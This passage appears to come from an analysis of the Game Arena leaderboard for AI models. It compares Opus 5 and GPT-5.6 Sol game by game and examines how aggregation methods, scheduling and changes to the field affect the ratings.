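| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
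| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action (a board game) | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Dark Hex (a board game with hidden stones) | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game (a team game) | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |

Opus 5 was much stronger in four of the board games, but it lost every game of chess. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in poker and bargaining, though the bargaining result is based on only ten games that were not drawn. A user who wants a model to negotiate would learn more from the bargaining row of the table than from the overall ratings.

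Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the leaderboard assumes one transitive strength can summarise a model's play across all the games. To see how much the ranking depends on their method, they tried six other ways of combining the results, such as averaging each model's rank or win rate across the games. Depending on the method, between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. No model moved more than five places, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five. The same four models also stayed on top when any one game was left out.

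This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on the formula. The formula mattered more in the Concordia contest, where the top five were much closer together than Game Arena's top five, which span 140 points. But in both contests the methods all use the same matches, so their agreement can't show that ten other games would produce the same order.

The ratings also depend on which pairs play most. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing one model at a time and letting the scheduler rate it again. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, and chance explained almost none of the difference. The simulated scheduler had stopped lopsided pairings after two episodes, while the real one had played about seven. A single rating can't fit strengths that vary from game to game, so playing more games against close rivals pulled the strongest models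 towards the middle. Hamilton and colleagues had proved that Elo ratings depend on the schedule in this way, and here the effect was as large as the gap between first and second place.

A model's rating can also change with its opponents and with the software that connects it to the games, even if the model stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 243.3 to 221.8 as the field grew from 23 models to 39, although its own entry did not change. Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 101 points after the organisers updated the connecting software.
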